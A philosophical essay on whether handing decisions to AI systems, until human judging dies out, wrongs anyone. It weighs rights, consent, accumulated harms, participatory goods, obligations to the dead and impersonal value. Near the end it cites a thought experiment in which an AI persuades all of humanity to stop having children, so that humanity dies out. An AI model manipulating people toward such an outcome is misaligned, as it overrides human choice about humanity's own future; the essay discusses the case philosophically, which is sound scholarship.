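Suppose people do have the right, and the invented country's systems decide 200,000 grave cases a year without offering anyone a human alternative. The state would then violate the right ten million times in the fifty years after the referendum. Each violation would give one person a complaint about one decision. Even together, these complaints would not amount to a complaint about the end of judging as a practice.

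A country could fully respect the right to be judged by a human by keeping a few hundred human judges, even if everybody else stopped weighing reasons about anything. It could also violate that right by letting machines sentence every offender, while people went on judging in their families and workplaces. The right hardly applies in private life. A man who asks his phone whether to forgive his brother isn't deciding anyone's case, and his brother never had a right to be forgiven.

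The right to opt out does give human judging some indirect protection. Opting out is pointless if nobody competent is left to decide instead, and someone who appealed to a human in the sixtieth year would get a judge who had never sentenced anybody. Ober and Tasioulas warn that judges who stop deciding real cases may lose their skill, but they treat this as a side effect, not part of the core case for the right. Even so, if people have the right, the state owes them enough trained judges to honour it. That would preserve a reserve of judges without giving the rest of the population any more practice in judging.

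### If everyone agrees

Susienka does not want to stop people from having AI judges if they prefer them, and so seems to treat the right to a human decision as one that its holder can waive. People who voted no in the referendum did not waive it. But suppose the vote had been unanimous, and every adult had freely and permanently given up the right.

The eight-year-old girl had no vote, so she would still have a complaint if a machine sentenced her at nineteen, as would everyone who grew up later. By the sixtieth year, nobody under 68 would have waived anything. The government could ask people again when they turned eighteen, but by then they might be choosing between an excellent machine and an untrained human judge.

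Whether the voters themselves are wronged depends largely on what they gave up. A man who lets a machine settle his parking fine can insist on a magistrate next time, unless he has given up the power ever to ask for one. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We usually respect people's choices out of respect for their liberty, and this choice abolishes it. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". He added that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money. Shany's account supports a similar conclusion, since human rights are inalienable. A person can decline to use such a right today without losing it.

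The voters did not become slaves. They kept their homes and friends, and parliament could have repealed the law in the eleventh year. The comparison is closer later, when too few people can judge for repeal to be practicable, but nobody voted for that stage. Mill's argument also shows only that a waiver should not bind someone who changes his mind. So a voter who asks for a human judge in the thirtieth year and hears that there are none can complain, but his neighbour cannot if he voted the same way and is happy with the machine until he dies.

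Susienka might say that the neighbour has still been degraded, because people who outsource grave decisions also damage their own dignity. They stop taking responsibility for their society and come to see themselves and others as having nothing to contribute to it. This may be a good reason not to outsource, but it is hard to turn into a complaint. If the voters owed it only to themselves to go on judging, they could release themselves from that duty.

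Such agreement may not be very free in practice. A firm that drops human sign-off because its rivals have done so hardly wants the change. Court delays also put pressure on people. Ober and Tasioulas cite backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and someone who can have a machine's ruling today or a person's in several years will probably take the machine's. A bad alternative does not by itself invalidate consent, since a patient who agrees to an amputation to save her life still consents. It matters more who made the alternative bad. A government that badly underfunded its courts and then offered machine rulings to the people waiting could not fairly hold them to their choice.

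When competition alone has made the alternative bad, there may be no one in particular to blame, and the consent may be valid. But the consent is weak evidence of what people wanted. Each firm may prefer to automate as long as the others do, even though all of them would have preferred a rule that stopped everyone from automating. Susienka is similarly cautious about a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suggests asking how much mistrust between people contributed to the result.

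### A thousand small delegations

Most countries would hand decisions to machines gradually, such as parking appeals one year and school exclusions the next, without ever holding such a referendum. Each step might wrong nobody, because the people affected had agreed to it or the matter was trivial, but all the steps together could still wrong someone.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example of this kind. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each connected to a machine. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end of the day the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's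 pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit thinks the torturers act as wrongly as before. One explanation is that a pain can get slightly worse without the victim noticing, so each torturer does a tiny amount of harm to each of a thousand people. Another is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On either explanation, a torturer can't excuse his act by saying that it made no difference.

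Suppose a country delegates a thousand kinds of decision to machines, one at a time, and each delegation removes a thousandth of the practice of judging. No one could detect the change after the first, but half the practice is gone after the five-hundredth and all of it after the last. Every minister who signed one of the orders can truthfully say that it made no perceptible difference. If the series as a whole wronged somebody, then by Parfit's reasoning none of them can use that as a defence.

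The equal shares are artificial. A practice probably behaves more like clean air, which Joel Feinberg discusses in *Harm to Others* (1984) as a case of accumulative harm. The exhaust from one car injures nobody, but above some threshold the exhaust from many cars makes people ill. Similarly, a country might delegate 599 kinds of decision while its law faculties kept teaching students to judge, and the six-hundredth might leave too few students for that teaching to continue. Blaming only the minister who signed the last order would be unfair, because that order would have been harmless without the other 599. Feinberg argues that an authority must decide how much everyone may emit, and that without such a scheme we often cannot tell which emissions are wrongful. By the same reasoning, the main responsibility for a gradual loss of judgment would fall on whoever could have set a limit and did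 not, normally parliament.

Unlike the torturers, the ministers had good reasons, such as shorter queues and fairer sentences. A more serious difference is that each of Parfit's victims has an undisputed claim not to be tortured. Everybody agrees that the thousand turns together wrong him, and the only puzzle is how to divide the responsibility. With the delegations, the claim itself is in dispute. Suppose that a thousand householders in a valley each cut down the cherry tree in their own garden, until no blossom is left in spring. Each tree was a thousandth of the display, and the trees were theirs to fell. A neighbour who loved the blossom has lost all of it, but to show that anyone wronged her, she has to show that the householders owed it to her to preserve the display.

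## Whether people are wronged when a practice they share dies out

The neighbour could have enjoyed the cherry blossom even if she had been the last person living in the valley, but she could not have had a conversation alone. If judging is more like conversation than like looking at blossom, someone who complains of its loss is complaining that other people have stopped doing something with her. To show that they wronged her, she has to show that they owed it to her to continue.

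### Goods that nobody can have alone

Goemans, in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, credits the legal theorist Denise Réaume with the term "participatory goods" for goods that people can enjoy only jointly. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, defines a participatory good as one that consists in an activity requiring more than one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* contrasts such goods with clean air. It may take a whole city to keep the air clean, but each resident would benefit just as much if nobody else were breathing it. A party is good for a guest only if other people are enjoying it too.

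A living language is the usual example. When a grandmother and her grandson joke in the language she grew up with, the good is the conversation itself, which they enjoy as they produce it. If he answers in another language, she keeps her vocabulary, grammar and memories but loses the shared talk she valued.

Judging is only partly like this. A magistrate can weigh the reasons for and against prison by herself. But she can answer for her decision only if someone asks her to and can tell a good answer from a bad one. People also often find out what they think about a hard case by hearing someone disagree. And her sentence settles what happens to the shoplifter only if the police, the prison and the public treat it as settled. If she were the last person who judged, she could still weigh reasons, but she would lose most of the parts of judging that depend on other people.

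### Why one person's interest is rarely enough

It is hard to show that anyone has a right to a whole way of life under the test that Raz (1988) set out in *The Nature of Rights*, a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*. A blog post, *Responsibilities that Do Not Derive from Rights* (2008), quotes his example of living in a beautiful and prosperous town, in a tolerant and cultured society. Raz agrees that this is in every resident's interest. But a society is tolerant and cultured only if a great many people behave in certain ways, and one resident's interest is not normally enough to give them all a duty to do so. A resident therefore has an interest in living in such a society but no right to it.

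As Morauta points out, Raz thinks individual rights to such goods are unlikely but not impossible. His argument also leaves room for duties that match nobody's right, and he gives the example of a government's duty to try to raise everyone's standard of living. The argument does not rule out a right that many people hold together, either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one pedestrian's interest in safe walkways would not oblige a city full of dangerous traffic to build them, but the interests of all its pedestrians might.

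Awkwardly, a right based on adding up interests protects a practice least when the practice is closest to extinction. Suppose that in the ninth year a million people in the invented country want human judges. Together they might have a right that the state keep some. By the fiftieth year only one person still wants them. She has lost more than any of the million had, because she has nobody to judge with, but the collective right is gone. That may be the correct result, since a city would not build walkways for one pedestrian either.

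Jeremy Waldron reached a similar conclusion by another route. *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987) examined the "new generation" of human rights that people were then claiming, such as rights to peace, economic development and a decent environment. Waldron argued that an individual cannot have a right to a communal good because the good is valuable to the members of a group considered together, not because one person's interest in it is too small. We cannot divide its value into separate benefits and ask whether one person's portion justifies a duty. The conviviality of a party, for example, belongs to the party and not to any of the guests. This argument does not rule out a group's right to the good.

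Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, replies that Waldron fails to distinguish what has a quality from who benefits from it. Conviviality is a quality of the party, but it is good for the guests. This seems right, because a man who stays at home with flu has missed something, and we can say how much it mattered to him without asking how much it mattered to the group. So a person who can no longer judge with others may have suffered a serious loss of her own.

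Marmor's own objection to rights of this kind is that a liberal society should leave people to decide what they value. A culture survives only if enough people value it, so a right to it would put others under a duty to value it too. Réaume doubts that such a duty is possible, because nobody can be made to take a genuine interest in the arts. Morauta answers with the example of a tired trumpeter who would rather stay at home but turns up to improvise with his jazz trio because he owes it to them. The music is as good as ever, so some participatory goods do not require willing participants.

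Judging seems to be one of them. Many countries compel people to sit on juries, and a juror who resents losing a week's work can still listen carefully and argue well. But jurors owe this service to the state, and perhaps to the defendant, not to a fellow juror who likes deliberating and would be sorry to see the custom end.

### The last person who wants to judge

Suppose a woman of thirty votes no in the invented country's referendum. For years afterwards she meets friends on Thursdays to argue about cases in the news and about their own families. Some of the friends die and others lose interest. In the fiftieth year she is seventy, and when she asks her neighbours whether a man was right to report his brother to the police, they kindly suggest that she ask her phone.

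The woman in the invented country is in a position like that of the last speaker of a language. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, a language of southern Alaska, died in 2008. She had helped a linguist record it, but a dictionary preserves words without anyone using them in conversation, just as an archive of old judgments would preserve reasons without anyone giving them. However, a last speaker can usually discuss almost anything in another language, while the woman has no second practice to turn to.

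Both of them are worse off than a chess player whose opponents have all given up the game. The chess player can still play a computer, and its moves are real moves, so she can really win or lose. The woman could argue with one of the country's systems, and it might answer her better than her friends ever did. That would keep her mind sharp, but it wouldn't decide anything. She wanted to settle things with people who would have to live with the result and could reproach her for it afterwards.

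Her interest is therefore weightier than the chess player's. In *Rights and Politics*, Raz calls things "framing goods" if they make a wide range of other goods possible, as general respect for property makes trade possible. Shared judgment is plausibly a framing good, since elections, refereeing and taking a friend's advice all draw on it. Raz adds that a society can replace one framing good with another and still flourish, so even if judgment is a framing good, it does not follow that anyone must preserve it.

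What she can claim depends on Morauta's distinction between two kinds of right to a participatory good. An "actualization right" is a right that the activity take place, and so that others take part. A "conditional right" is only a right to take part if enough others choose to. The right to marry is conditional, because it does not oblige anyone to marry the person who has it.

She certainly has the conditional right. Nobody may break up her Thursday meetings or punish her for holding them. The right should also cover two neighbours who quarrel over a fence and agree to let her settle it. If parliament voided such agreements, it would prevent willing people from judging together, and all three could complain.

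A fair chance to persuade people is a further, more demanding claim. Marmor denies that anyone has a right to a common good, but accepts that once such a good exists, people may have a right not to be shut out of it and a right to a fair share of the resources that sustain it. If the country pays for chess clubs and choirs, it should not refuse her a room. She might also ask schools to teach people to weigh reasons, because those who have never done so can hardly consider her case for it. She could put that case in the tenth year to voters who knew what they were giving up, but in the fiftieth year her listeners would ask the systems whether she was right.

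One old woman's interest could not justify the cost of the lessons by itself, but other people's interests may count too. Raz observes that the right to vote gets much of its force from everybody's interest in living in a democracy, including that of children, who can't vote. If the woman is one of the last people able to teach judging, children's interest in learning it also supports her claim to a classroom. The state would have to provide the room and the timetable, but it would not have to make anybody agree with her.

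Someone whose shared practice is dying out cannot claim a right to her neighbours' participation. That would give her a say over how they spend their evenings and use their minds that none of them has over hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the example of a man who is the only person in his nation with a right to its self-government. Everyone else would have to live in a self-governing nation because of his right, regardless of their own rights.

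People who have taken on a commitment are an exception, as the trumpeter had by joining a trio. Marmor similarly notes that nobody can demand a friendship, but that friends can make demands on each other. If the last two members of the Thursday group simply stopped coming after twenty years, they would owe her an explanation and probably some notice, but not another twenty years of attendance.

### The Torres Strait Islanders

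Courts and similar bodies have sometimes treated the loss of a shared way of life as a wrong to individuals. The best-known recent case is *Daniel Billy and others v. Australia*, decided in July 2022 and reported in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2023). Eight people from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, complained for themselves and for six of their children. The rising sea had flooded their villages, scattered the bones from family graves and made their gardens salty. The seasons had become unpredictable, so traditional knowledge about them was harder to pass on. They said some ceremonies had meaning only on their own land, and Australia did not dispute that they could not practise their culture on the mainland.

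The Committee found that Australia had violated Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects private life, family and home, and Article 27, which protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their culture. It found these violations mainly because the government built sea walls late and did not explain why. Islanders had been raising the problem since the 1990s, so the government could have foreseen the danger. The Committee did not find a violation of the right to life. It described the rights in Article 27 as individual rights, but ones that depend on the group's ability to maintain its culture. It said that Australia must compensate the complainants, consult their communities and continue to protect the islands.

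One dissenting member, Carlos Gómez Martínez, objected that the Committee had never explained how the same sea walls could be adequate for the right to life and inadequate for home and culture. His criticism of the reasoning was fair, but a wall might be built in time to save people's lives and still be too late to save their graves and gardens.

The decision can be reconciled with Raz, even though it gives individuals a right concerning a culture that none of them could have alone. All the resulting duties fell on a government, which had to build, pay and consult. Nobody had to fish, keep a garden or attend a ceremony. Marmor had argued that minorities who claim cultural rights are really claiming the material conditions in which their culture can survive, and a sea wall is one of those conditions.

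Other branches of law do not necessarily recognise the loss either. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), two island elders sued the government for negligence. The judge accepted that climate change had damaged Ailan Kastom, the islanders' body of customs and beliefs, and that they had suffered a collective loss. The elders still lost, partly because Australian negligence law does not currently compensate for the loss of a culture. The judge also held that emissions targets were a matter for politics, and that no one could show that Australia's low targets had materially contributed to the harm. NITV Radio (2026) reported in July that community leaders were going back to court to argue that the government owed them a duty of care.

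Unlike the islands, the invented country has no outsider to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Réaume's group rights hold against outsiders, who must not interfere and may have to help. They do not entitle a linguistic minority to force its own reluctant members to speak the language. When a whole country gives up judging, everyone belongs to the group, including those who ended the practice, who once took part in it themselves.

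But the lack of an outside cause matters less than whether people want to keep the practice. The Committee faulted Australia for failing to protect people from something that many countries had caused together, and did not need to decide that Australia had raised the sea. By the same reasoning, a state could wrong its citizens by standing by while competition between firms destroyed a practice they were trying to keep. The islanders were trying to keep theirs, but in the invented country nearly everyone had stopped wanting to judge, so the government would have had to protect the practice from its own citizens.

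Some communities within the country might be in the islanders' position. Suppose a religious minority has always taken its quarrels to a council of elders and wants to continue, but parliament makes the systems' rulings final in those quarrels too. The majority is an outsider to that minority, whose members could make much the same complaint as the islanders. Article 27 would not help the seventy-year-old woman, because wanting to judge does not make her a member of an ethnic, religious or linguistic minority.

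### The generation that lives through the change

One of the elders who sued, Pabai Pabai, told the Federal Court of Australia that if his island, Boigu, were gone, he could no longer say he was a Boigu man: "I will become nobody." He was describing the loss of more than a home or an income. In *Radical Hope* (2006), a study of the Crow people of the northern Great Plains, the philosopher Jonathan Lear tried to say what such a loss consists in.

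The Crow had lived by hunting buffalo and defending their territory against the Sioux and other rivals. During a battle, a warrior might plant a decorated stick, called a coup-stick, in the ground to mark a place from which he would not retreat. In the 1880s, with the buffalo nearly extinct and the United States government forbidding war between tribes, the Crow settled on a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later told his life story to a white friend but would say little about the years after the buffalo went away, when, he said, "nothing happened".

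Lear takes this remark seriously, even though the Crow still married, farmed and went to court. They had understood what they did as part of a life of hunting and fighting. Once that life was impossible, a man could neither plant a coup-stick nor fail to plant one. He might push the same stick into the ground, but he would no longer be doing what his grandfather did. Even cooking a meal had once helped prepare people for the hunt or for battle. Lear thinks the Crow lost the concepts they had used to make sense of their acts, including their idea of bravery. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, said that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

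Something similar could happen to a magistrate in the invented country who had spent twenty years trying to be fair without being soft. After the referendum she can no longer be a fair judge or an unfair one. People may still use the word "merciful", perhaps of the systems, but nothing she does will count as showing mercy to a defendant. She has lost the standard by which she measured her life, and a pension does not replace it.

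This is why victims are easiest to find among people who live through the change. They had built their lives around the ideals before those ideals stopped applying. People born on the reservation decades later suffered other losses, but they could not lose a warrior's life they had never begun. The third group in the invented country never hoped to be fair judges, so nobody disappointed them in that respect.

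The Crow were also wronged, because other people destroyed the herds and took much of their land. By contrast, most of the first group voted for the change, and a magistrate who voted yes can mourn the loss but has a weak complaint. Those who voted no have a stronger complaint, as do children who were old enough in the tenth year to have begun caring about fairness.

Lear's book is also about how a people can survive such a loss. As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that the elders took as a warning that the old life would end, and as advice to watch other people carefully and learn from them. He led the Crow through the change in the hope that some good way of living would follow, although he could not yet say what it would be. This took unusual judgment, because he could no longer rely on the old rules to decide what to do and still had to defend his choices to his people. A people who had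 lost their judgment would find it much harder to follow his example.

### Whether the dead have a claim

The dead, who did not vote in the referendum, include the people who built the courts, developed the sciences and fought for self-government, often making great sacrifices for people they would never meet. It is natural to feel that abandoning their work lets them down.

Janna Thompson, an Australian philosopher, has done most to turn this feeling into an argument. In *Intergenerational Justice* (2009), she starts from what she calls lifetime-transcending interests, interests in things that happen before people are born or after they die. A woman may care what becomes of her children, her reputation or the museum she founded, and reasonably think that her successors owe these concerns some respect. People who make such demands of their successors can hardly dismiss the demands of their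 predecessors. Thompson does not think, however, that the dead may dictate to the living.

Jonathan Knutzen's "Unfinished Business" (2023) is about human extinction, but it is sometimes useful here too. Knutzen develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that it would be a pity if humanity died out soon, because it would leave important business unfinished, meaning things still worth achieving. If people stopped judging, they might abandon some of that business even though humanity survived. But a cathedral can be worth finishing even if its first masons would not have minded its being abandoned. Similarly, humanity's unfinished business gives the living a reason to continue without showing that they owe it to anyone.

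The standard objection is that the dead have no interests left. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. A dead judge cannot be disappointed, and she no longer has a life that could go worse. On the interest theory, it is hard to see how anyone could owe her anything.

George Pitcher replied in 1984 that the victim is the living person who once had the interest, not the corpse. Writing while Ronald Reagan was in office, he argued that if the world were blown to pieces during the next president's term, it would already be true that Reagan was the second-to-last president. The disaster would make this true of Reagan without changing him retroactively. Similarly, if a woman spends her life building a court and her successors close it a year after her funeral, it was already true while she was working that her work would come to nothing. Joel Feinberg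 accepted this account in *Harm to Others*.

The reply works best for people whose aims depended on what happened later. Those aims differed, so the dead do not all have the same complaint, and many have no complaint at all. A reformer who set up a small-claims court so that poor tenants could get their deposits back might be delighted with a machine that returned them in an afternoon. A suffragette who went to prison in 1912 wanted women to take part in governing, not merely to be well governed, and the invented country defeats that aim however good its laws are.

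The suffragette is dead and cannot release the living from whatever they owe her, so the referendum could not waive her claim. If that claim were a veto, no generation could give up anything its ancestors had suffered for, including their wars and their religions. More plausibly, the living owe it to her to take her reasons seriously before they undo her work. The voters of the tenth year could have done that by arguing the matter through, and still voted yes. Assuming the dead can be wronged, the voters wronged her only if they gave up self-government without asking why she had wanted it.

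## The loss as something bad for no one in particular

Suppose the voters had asked why the suffragette wanted to govern herself, and the woman with the Thursday meetings had changed her mind and voted yes. Neither the dead nor the last holdout would then have much to complain about. Many people would still think the world had lost something valuable. On the impersonal view they are right, because judging has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. A world without it is therefore worse even if nobody in that world is worse off.

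### Two equally happy countries

We can test this view by comparing the invented country with a second one, where people still make the judgments. Magistrates sentence shoplifters, and families argue about whether to move a mother into a home. They make more mistakes than the systems do, but better weather and richer soil exactly make up for the mistakes. Both countries have the same number of people, whose lives go equally well. If the second country is still better in some respect, something other than welfare makes it better. Someone who holds the impersonal view needs to claim only that the second country is better in some such respect, not that it is better overall or that anyone should give anything up to make the first more like it.

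In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for whether something is good for its own sake. We imagine it existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. Moore's best-known example compares two worlds that nobody will ever see, one of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a single heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. The test excludes usefulness, because a thing that exists alone can't be useful for anything.

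Moore's own conclusions do little to support the impersonal view. He did not think unseen beauty was worth much, and in *The Ideal*, the book's last chapter, he says the most valuable things by far are certain states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. The people of the invented country still have their friends and their music, so they can still enjoy both kinds of good.

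The test also works poorly for things that have final value because of how they are related to other things. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Someone may treasure it for its own sake, but only because she wore it, and in an otherwise empty universe it would be just a dress. Judging cannot even exist in isolation, because nobody can pass a sentence where there is no offender, no victim and nobody to object.

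So we have to leave the people in and compare whole countries, and then it is hard to know what we are reacting to. Someone who prefers the second country may imagine, even after being told otherwise, that people in the first are secretly bored or that one software fault could bring disaster. He also makes judgments himself, perhaps for a living, and may be partial to what he knows. His preference is therefore weak evidence that judging has final value.

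### Whether anything can be worse without being worse for someone

People who hold the person-affecting view think they can settle the comparison in advance, because the first country can't be worse if nobody is worse off in it. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, calls this principle "the Slogan" and complains that people usually invoke it by asking, rhetorically, how a change could make things worse if it leaves nobody worse off. They often ask this about equality. In a world where half the people are blind, blinding everyone else would make people more equal, but most of us think it would not improve the world in any way. The Slogan supports that conclusion only if it means that nothing can be worse in *any* respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. Opponents of the impersonal view need the same strong version, because that view holds only that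 the first country is worse in one respect.

Temkin's counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than sinners, in proportion to what each group deserves. In the second, nobody fares worse than in the first, but the worst mass murderers fare better than the kindest saints. The Slogan implies that the second afterlife is not worse in any respect. Most people would find that hard to accept, and anyone who rejects it accepts that an outcome can be bad in a way that isn't bad for anyone.

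A defender of the Slogan can give up the idea that people should get what they deserve, but many other ideals also seem to conflict with the Slogan. The best reply is that most of them don't. Ramsay (2005), in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, argues that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be understood in terms of what is good or bad for people. Holtug (2003), in *Good for Whom?*, adds that Temkin has not ruled out that some theory of welfare could support the Slogan. Someone who takes this line would say that the loss of human judgment seems bad because judging is good for the people who do it.

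Whether this works depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists in pleasant experiences, the third group has lost nothing. The same is true if it consists in getting what one wants, because the group's members don't want to judge. They are worse off only if judging is good for people whatever they feel or want. In that case, we cannot assume that the two countries are equally well off, because the first would need some further advantage to make up for what its people lack.

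Temkin thinks that this kind of defence saves the Slogan "only by robbing it of its teeth". Once the list of things that are good for people is long enough, an egalitarian can add equality to it, and nobody can use the Slogan to dismiss an ideal without first showing that the ideal isn't good for people. That seems right. A defender of the Slogan may still conclude that the loss of judging is bad, but will call it a harm to the people concerned, which would change who could complain about it.

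Some philosophers go further and doubt that it makes sense to call one state of affairs simply better than another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rethinking the Good*, a review of a later book, reports that Temkin finds this view bizarre. Calling it bizarre is not much of an argument, though most people do seem to understand the question about the two afterlives. Even if Temkin is right, he has shown only that impersonal bads are possible. Someone could agree that it is bad when murderers fare better than saints and still see nothing bad about a country without magistrates.

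### Why keep a practice that already exists

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason to think that judging has value beyond its results. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines teaching chess to a bright child who would rather have sweets. The child gets some for playing and more for winning, and so has every reason to cheat. With luck, the child eventually comes to care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to chess because people can get them only by playing chess or a similar game, and need experience of it to recognise them. Sweets are an external good, since there are other ways to get them. He reserves the word "practice" for complex cooperative activities with internal goods and standards of excellence, which include farming but not planting turnips.

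Sentencing fits this account well. A consistent and effective sentence is largely an external good, which the systems supply. A magistrate who learns to be fair without being soft achieves something she could not have got any other way. The account fits private life less well. A woman deciding whether to forgive her brother isn't taking part in a practice with its own history and standards, although she needs the kind of judgment that MacIntyre thought every practice requires.

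On MacIntyre's account, the loss is also bad for people. Internal goods benefit those who take part in a practice and their community, so losing these goods would make someone's life poorer, at least among the participants. The account explains what is lost when people let a practice die out, as they often do with games, but it does not show that anyone must keep the practice going.

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to produce a slightly better one cares about the beauty and not about the statue. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists two further grounds for conservation, which Cohen discussed more briefly. One is that something may matter to people because of their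 relationship to it, and the other is that we should accept some things as given instead of reshaping them.

In the tenth year, this principle lets a defender of human judges admit that the systems decide better and still say that the courts are worth keeping. But Nebel raises a difficulty about lost things that we could restore. Suppose All Souls, the Oxford college that Cohen was fond of, turned itself into a Christian rock record label. Cohen would surely have wanted to reverse the change, but a principle about preserving what exists gives a reason to preserve the record label, if it has any final value. By the sixtieth year, the way of life that exists in the invented country is one that people have lived contentedly for two generations, so Cohen's principle would count in favour of keeping it.

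The principle fits particular things, such as a court with its own history and habits, better than it fits human judging in general. But Nebel suggests that we can also be conservative about kinds of things. If people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, we could regret the loss even if they felt better on the whole. The loss of human judging might be similar, though the comparison is persuasive partly because we assume that sexual pleasure is good for people.

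*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) shows that someone who wants to produce as much value as possible can explain many of Cohen's cases. An old thing may be valuable partly because of its history, which a replacement would lack. A new court would then have to be better by a wider margin to justify replacing an old one. On this view, the value of old courts is easy to weigh against other things, but replacing them with good enough machines would be justified.

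Nebel's own proposal is that we should preserve some things because that is good for *them*. Ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, and cutting off a conversation before it reaches its point is bad for the conversation. Nebel thinks works of art and relationships may be worth caring about for their own sakes in this way. If practices are too, the referendum was bad for the practice of judging, which, unlike a conversation, has no natural end as long as people have things to decide. But it is hard to believe that a practice has interests, and it may be clearer to say that its ending was bad without saying it was bad for the practice.

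Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, ties the reason to preserve things to the people who value them. In his view, to value something is partly to want it to last, and traditions are practices that people set up so that what they value can outlive them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines someone who will live a normal life but knows that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after her death. She would probably lose interest in much of what she does, even though none of it would be cut short in her lifetime. A cancer researcher might stop looking for a cure. Much of what we care about now depends on our expecting other people to come after us.

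This fits some parts of judging. A magistrate in the ninth year who trains her juniors and writes careful rulings for later courts to follow would lose much of the point of her work if she knew there would be no later courts. That knowledge would matter much less to a man deciding whether to forgive his brother. But only people who value judging have the reasons Scheffler describes, so the reasons disappear as those people die or lose interest, and by the sixtieth year there might be nobody left who has them.

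This raises a general objection to the impersonal view, that nothing has value unless somebody values it. Nebel answers by pointing to works of art and ecosystems that we would have reason to save even though nobody has recognised their value. The painting in the attic was one of these. A weaker version of the objection would require only that somebody be able to appreciate the thing, and people of the sixtieth year might learn to appreciate judging if someone taught them. Unlike a painting, though, judging exists only while people are doing it. Keeping it would therefore mean finding people willing to judge or making others do so, which raises the separate question of what a state may force people to do.

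In *Impersonal Value, Universal Value, and the Scope of Cultural Heritage*, Matthes (2015) asks a different question: for whom is a thing valuable? He says he has no reason to treasure a stranger's family heirloom, although he should not smash it. Anybody has a reason to value Niagara Falls, though it is no mistake to take no interest in it. Matthes calls something impersonally valuable if everyone has some reason to value it, even if their reasons differ. This is not the same as its loss being bad for no one, and either can be true without the other.

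Disputes about heritage are often about whether objects matter to all humanity or mainly to the people whose history they belong to. People disagreed about this in the case of the pottery and other objects from Machu Picchu that Yale University's museum held for about a century. The case for mattering to everyone is stronger for judging than for pottery, because everyone has decisions to make. Matthes's account therefore fits judging well, but it does not show that people must take up judging. He thinks that everyone should *respect* whatever others have good reason to value, for instance by not destroying it. A parliament that abolishes human courts may be failing to respect judging, but people who gradually stop arguing about hard cases probably aren't.

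### The death of a language

All of these accounts apply at least as well to languages, which may be the best comparison for the loss of human judgment. A grandson who answers his grandmother in another language can say everything he wants, and his children will speak the new language as fluently as anyone. Nobody in the family needs to be worse off, but when the last speakers of the old language die, the world loses puns, verse forms and ways of being rude that no other language quite has. Many people think this is bad even if the family chose freely.

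Injustice complicates this example, because families often did not choose freely. Schools in many countries punished children for speaking their parents' language, so part of what we regret when such a language dies is the injustice to those children. To see whether the death of a language is impersonally bad, we have to imagine one whose speakers gave it up without pressure and never missed it. Many people would still regret its death, though less strongly.

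The greatest difference between the death of a language and the loss of human judgment is that one language gives way to another. When Eyak died in 2008, people in southern Alaska still had a language to speak, and thousands of other languages remained. If human judging ended everywhere, nothing of the same kind would take its place in human life. It would be more like people giving up language altogether because machines communicated for them. A dead language can also come back. Hebrew became an everyday language again after centuries of use mainly in prayer and scholarship, but the people who revived it could plan the revival in other languages they already spoke. People who had stopped judging would have no such substitute, because deciding to start again would itself require judgment.

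However, the systems that would replace human judging may or may not be judging themselves. They decide cases and perhaps weigh reasons, but it is more doubtful that they can answer for their decisions. A system can produce a good defence of a sentence on request, but it is not clear that an angry shopkeeper could blame it for anything, or that it could regret having been wrong. The invented country has decisions without judging unless the systems do all this, in which case its loss resembles a language passing from one people to another.

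The impersonal view therefore depends on whether machines can judge, which matters less to some of the other complaints. The eight-year-old girl missed out on an education in judging, whether or not the systems that replaced her teachers could judge. A defender of the impersonal view could avoid this dependence by saying that only *human* judging has final value, but then she has to explain why it matters who does the judging.

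### What else would end with humanity

Philosophers have debated a similar question about human extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) asks whether extinction caused by an AI far more capable than people would be bad apart from the harm to those who died. Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. On "equivalence views", only going extinct can be bad. On "further-loss views", the absence of humanity is an additional loss. "Pro-extinctionists" think this absence would be an improvement because it would end human suffering or spare the rest of nature, although most of them reject killing people to achieve it.

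One of Torres's cases separates these views. An AI uses good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. Nobody is killed or coerced. Someone with an equivalence view would not object, but the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

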